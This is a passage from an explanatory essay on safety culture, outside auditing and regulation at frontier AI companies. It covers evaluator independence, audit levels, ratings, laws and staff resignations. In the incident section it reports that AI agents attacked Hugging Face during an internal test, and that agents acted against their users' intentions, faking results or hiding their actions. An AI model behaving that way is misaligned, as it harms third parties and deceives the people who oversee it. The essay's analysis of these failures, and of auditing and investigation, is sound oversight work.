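Money is a bigger worry with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic announced as a partner in September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. The joint investment does not break that rule, but it gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic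 happy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit job and an AI company. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also grades audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more for themselves and examine the organisation as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

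METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards the second level, while most of OpenAI's assessments are too narrow to reach it. An accurate finding about an AI system can also become misleading within days or weeks, so a six-week visit may reveal how a company works but cannot provide assurance about its next model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators of frontier models often have too little access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. They propose a shared vocabulary for different kinds of access, which would make it harder for two companies to promise "deep access" and mean quite different things.

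### Investigating what went wrong

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR asked AI companies to record all such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst. It wanted independent researchers to lead or at least review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had faked results or hidden what they had done.

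METR wants investigators to find out what the agents were trying to achieve, whether they deceived anyone, and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. The investigators would rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might train a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a shorter one could establish the basic facts first.

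This goes well beyond the six-day inquiry that OpenAI later allowed. But most of METR's questions are about why the model misbehaved, and an investigation could answer all of them without finding out who ignored a warning. Interviews with staff would help only if investigators were allowed to ask about decisions as well as models. Aviation accident investigators, by comparison, normally examine the aircraft, the crew and the airline.

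### Ratings and published documents

Customers and governments cannot send their own evaluators into every company, so some rely on ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety policies, plans for preventing an existential catastrophe, governance, and information sharing. No company received an overall grade above C+.

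The index depends partly on what companies publish and on their answers to a questionnaire. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that government institutes and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research had tested its o3 model before release, and that it had given testers early versions as well as the final candidates. A company that cannot give such an answer deserves a lower grade, but the answer does not show how long the testers had or whether an alarming result would have delayed the launch.

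Published reports can also be accurate and still omit something important. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

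The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but the public version left out how close and uncertain the estimate was. An outsider who graded Anthropic on its published report would have given it credit for clarity that the private report lacked. Companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, and a rating that penalised every redaction would encourage them to write less down. A company's response to a bad result is better evidence of its culture than the number of documents it has published.

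### What the law requires

Governments can require some of these controls, and a few already do. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it requires or would require | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks | Yes |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A healthy risk culture and "appropriate" access for outside evaluators | Only the Act is binding; companies can sign the code as a way to comply with it |
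| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, and protection for some whistleblowers | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress | A federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models | No, none is law |

The EU code comes closest to regulating culture directly. Companies that sign it promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the code's examples of such a culture, leaders make their commitment clear, staff can challenge decisions about serious risks, and people who assess risks have enough independence and no incentive to play them down. Employees also say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and the company acts on the reports it receives.

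An inspector could look for most of these signs. The surveys are the weakest evidence, since staff on the Snorre A platform also gave reassuring answers before the blowout. The company's record of acting on reports would be better, because an inspector could choose some reports and check what happened to each. The code's wording on outside evaluators is even vaguer because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not define "appropriate" access.

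In California, a large AI developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so breaking its own safety policy can now be illegal. This gives the company a reason to promise less, because it writes the framework itself and can revise it.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among the protected recipients, even though their staff may work alongside the company's engineers. An engineer who tells METR about an ignored warning may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

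Lawsuits can also uncover facts that companies would not volunteer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has not ruled on these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal messages that none of OpenAI's assessors can see.

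The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of keeping that pledge. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Standards for internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. The auditors will therefore start before anyone has settled what they should check, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that checks very little.

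The three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They would all set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

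Requiring approval before release would shift the burden of proof to the company, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for serious alerts. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a law that covered only releases would not have stopped them. Government evaluators inside the company might have had a better chance of doing so. Liability addresses Manheim's point about outsiders, since a company that has to pay for damage has more reason to prevent it, but it would do little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

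Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill of its own, which would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company would revise that part and that states could keep their whistleblower laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objects that Anthropic had promised to accept such overrides only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, which the draft did not contain.

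### Leaving, staying and speaking out

Until inspectors and courts produce more evidence, much of what outsiders know about these cultures comes from people who have left. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever, who led the same team, left within days of Leike but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

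Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. If this account is accurate, a company can understand the risks far better than its competitor and still behave in much the same way.

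Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with part of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Their posts show that people who stay are not necessarily satisfied, and suggest that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of open criticism, at least from senior staff.

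While working at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak similarly wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI later fired him, and he and the company disagree about why. Jasmine Wang, one of the other two researchers who lost their jobs, concluded that people who raise concerns "could be next, without being told why", according to The Indian Express.

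The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) on the day the three released their letter. Two years earlier, Leike had instead asked OpenAI's remaining employees to change its culture and told them he was counting on them. Coxon's description of Anthropic contains another argument for staying, which is that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it should be the people who take the danger seriously.

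The effect of resigning depends largely on who replaces the person who leaves. If a careful engineer resigns and the company hires a careless one, its models may become more dangerous, and the company loses someone who might object to a bad decision. But if enough skilled people left together, the company might have to slow down or change its practices to keep the rest. An employee who stays to exert influence should be able to name a decision that went differently as a result, because claiming influence can also be an excuse for keeping a well-paid job.

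A public resignation is weaker evidence about a company than it may seem. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 4,000 employees and that each one who is seriously worried has a 5% chance of resigning publicly in a given year. If 40 people are worried, the chance of at least one public resignation is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If 400 are worried, the chance of at least one resignation is almost 100%. One resignation is therefore weak evidence of whether 1% or 10% of a company's staff are worried. The number of resignations would be more informative, since we would expect about two in the first case and 20 in the second.

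The number of public critics depends on how free people are to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts required employees to remain silent and let the company take back stock options it had already granted. Employees who didn't criticise the company publicly before then were not necessarily content, and some of the later increase in criticism may only mean that speaking out had become less risky. Signing a petition takes less sacrifice than resigning, so petitions probably reach more of the people who are worried. Wang counted 1,386 signatures on the statement calling for slower AI development and guessed that they came from 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never got round to it.

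Former employees are most useful when they make claims that others can check. Leike claimed that OpenAI preferred "shiny products" to safety, which nobody can measure. He also claimed that the company had not provided the computing power it promised for safety work, and an auditor with access to its records could check that.
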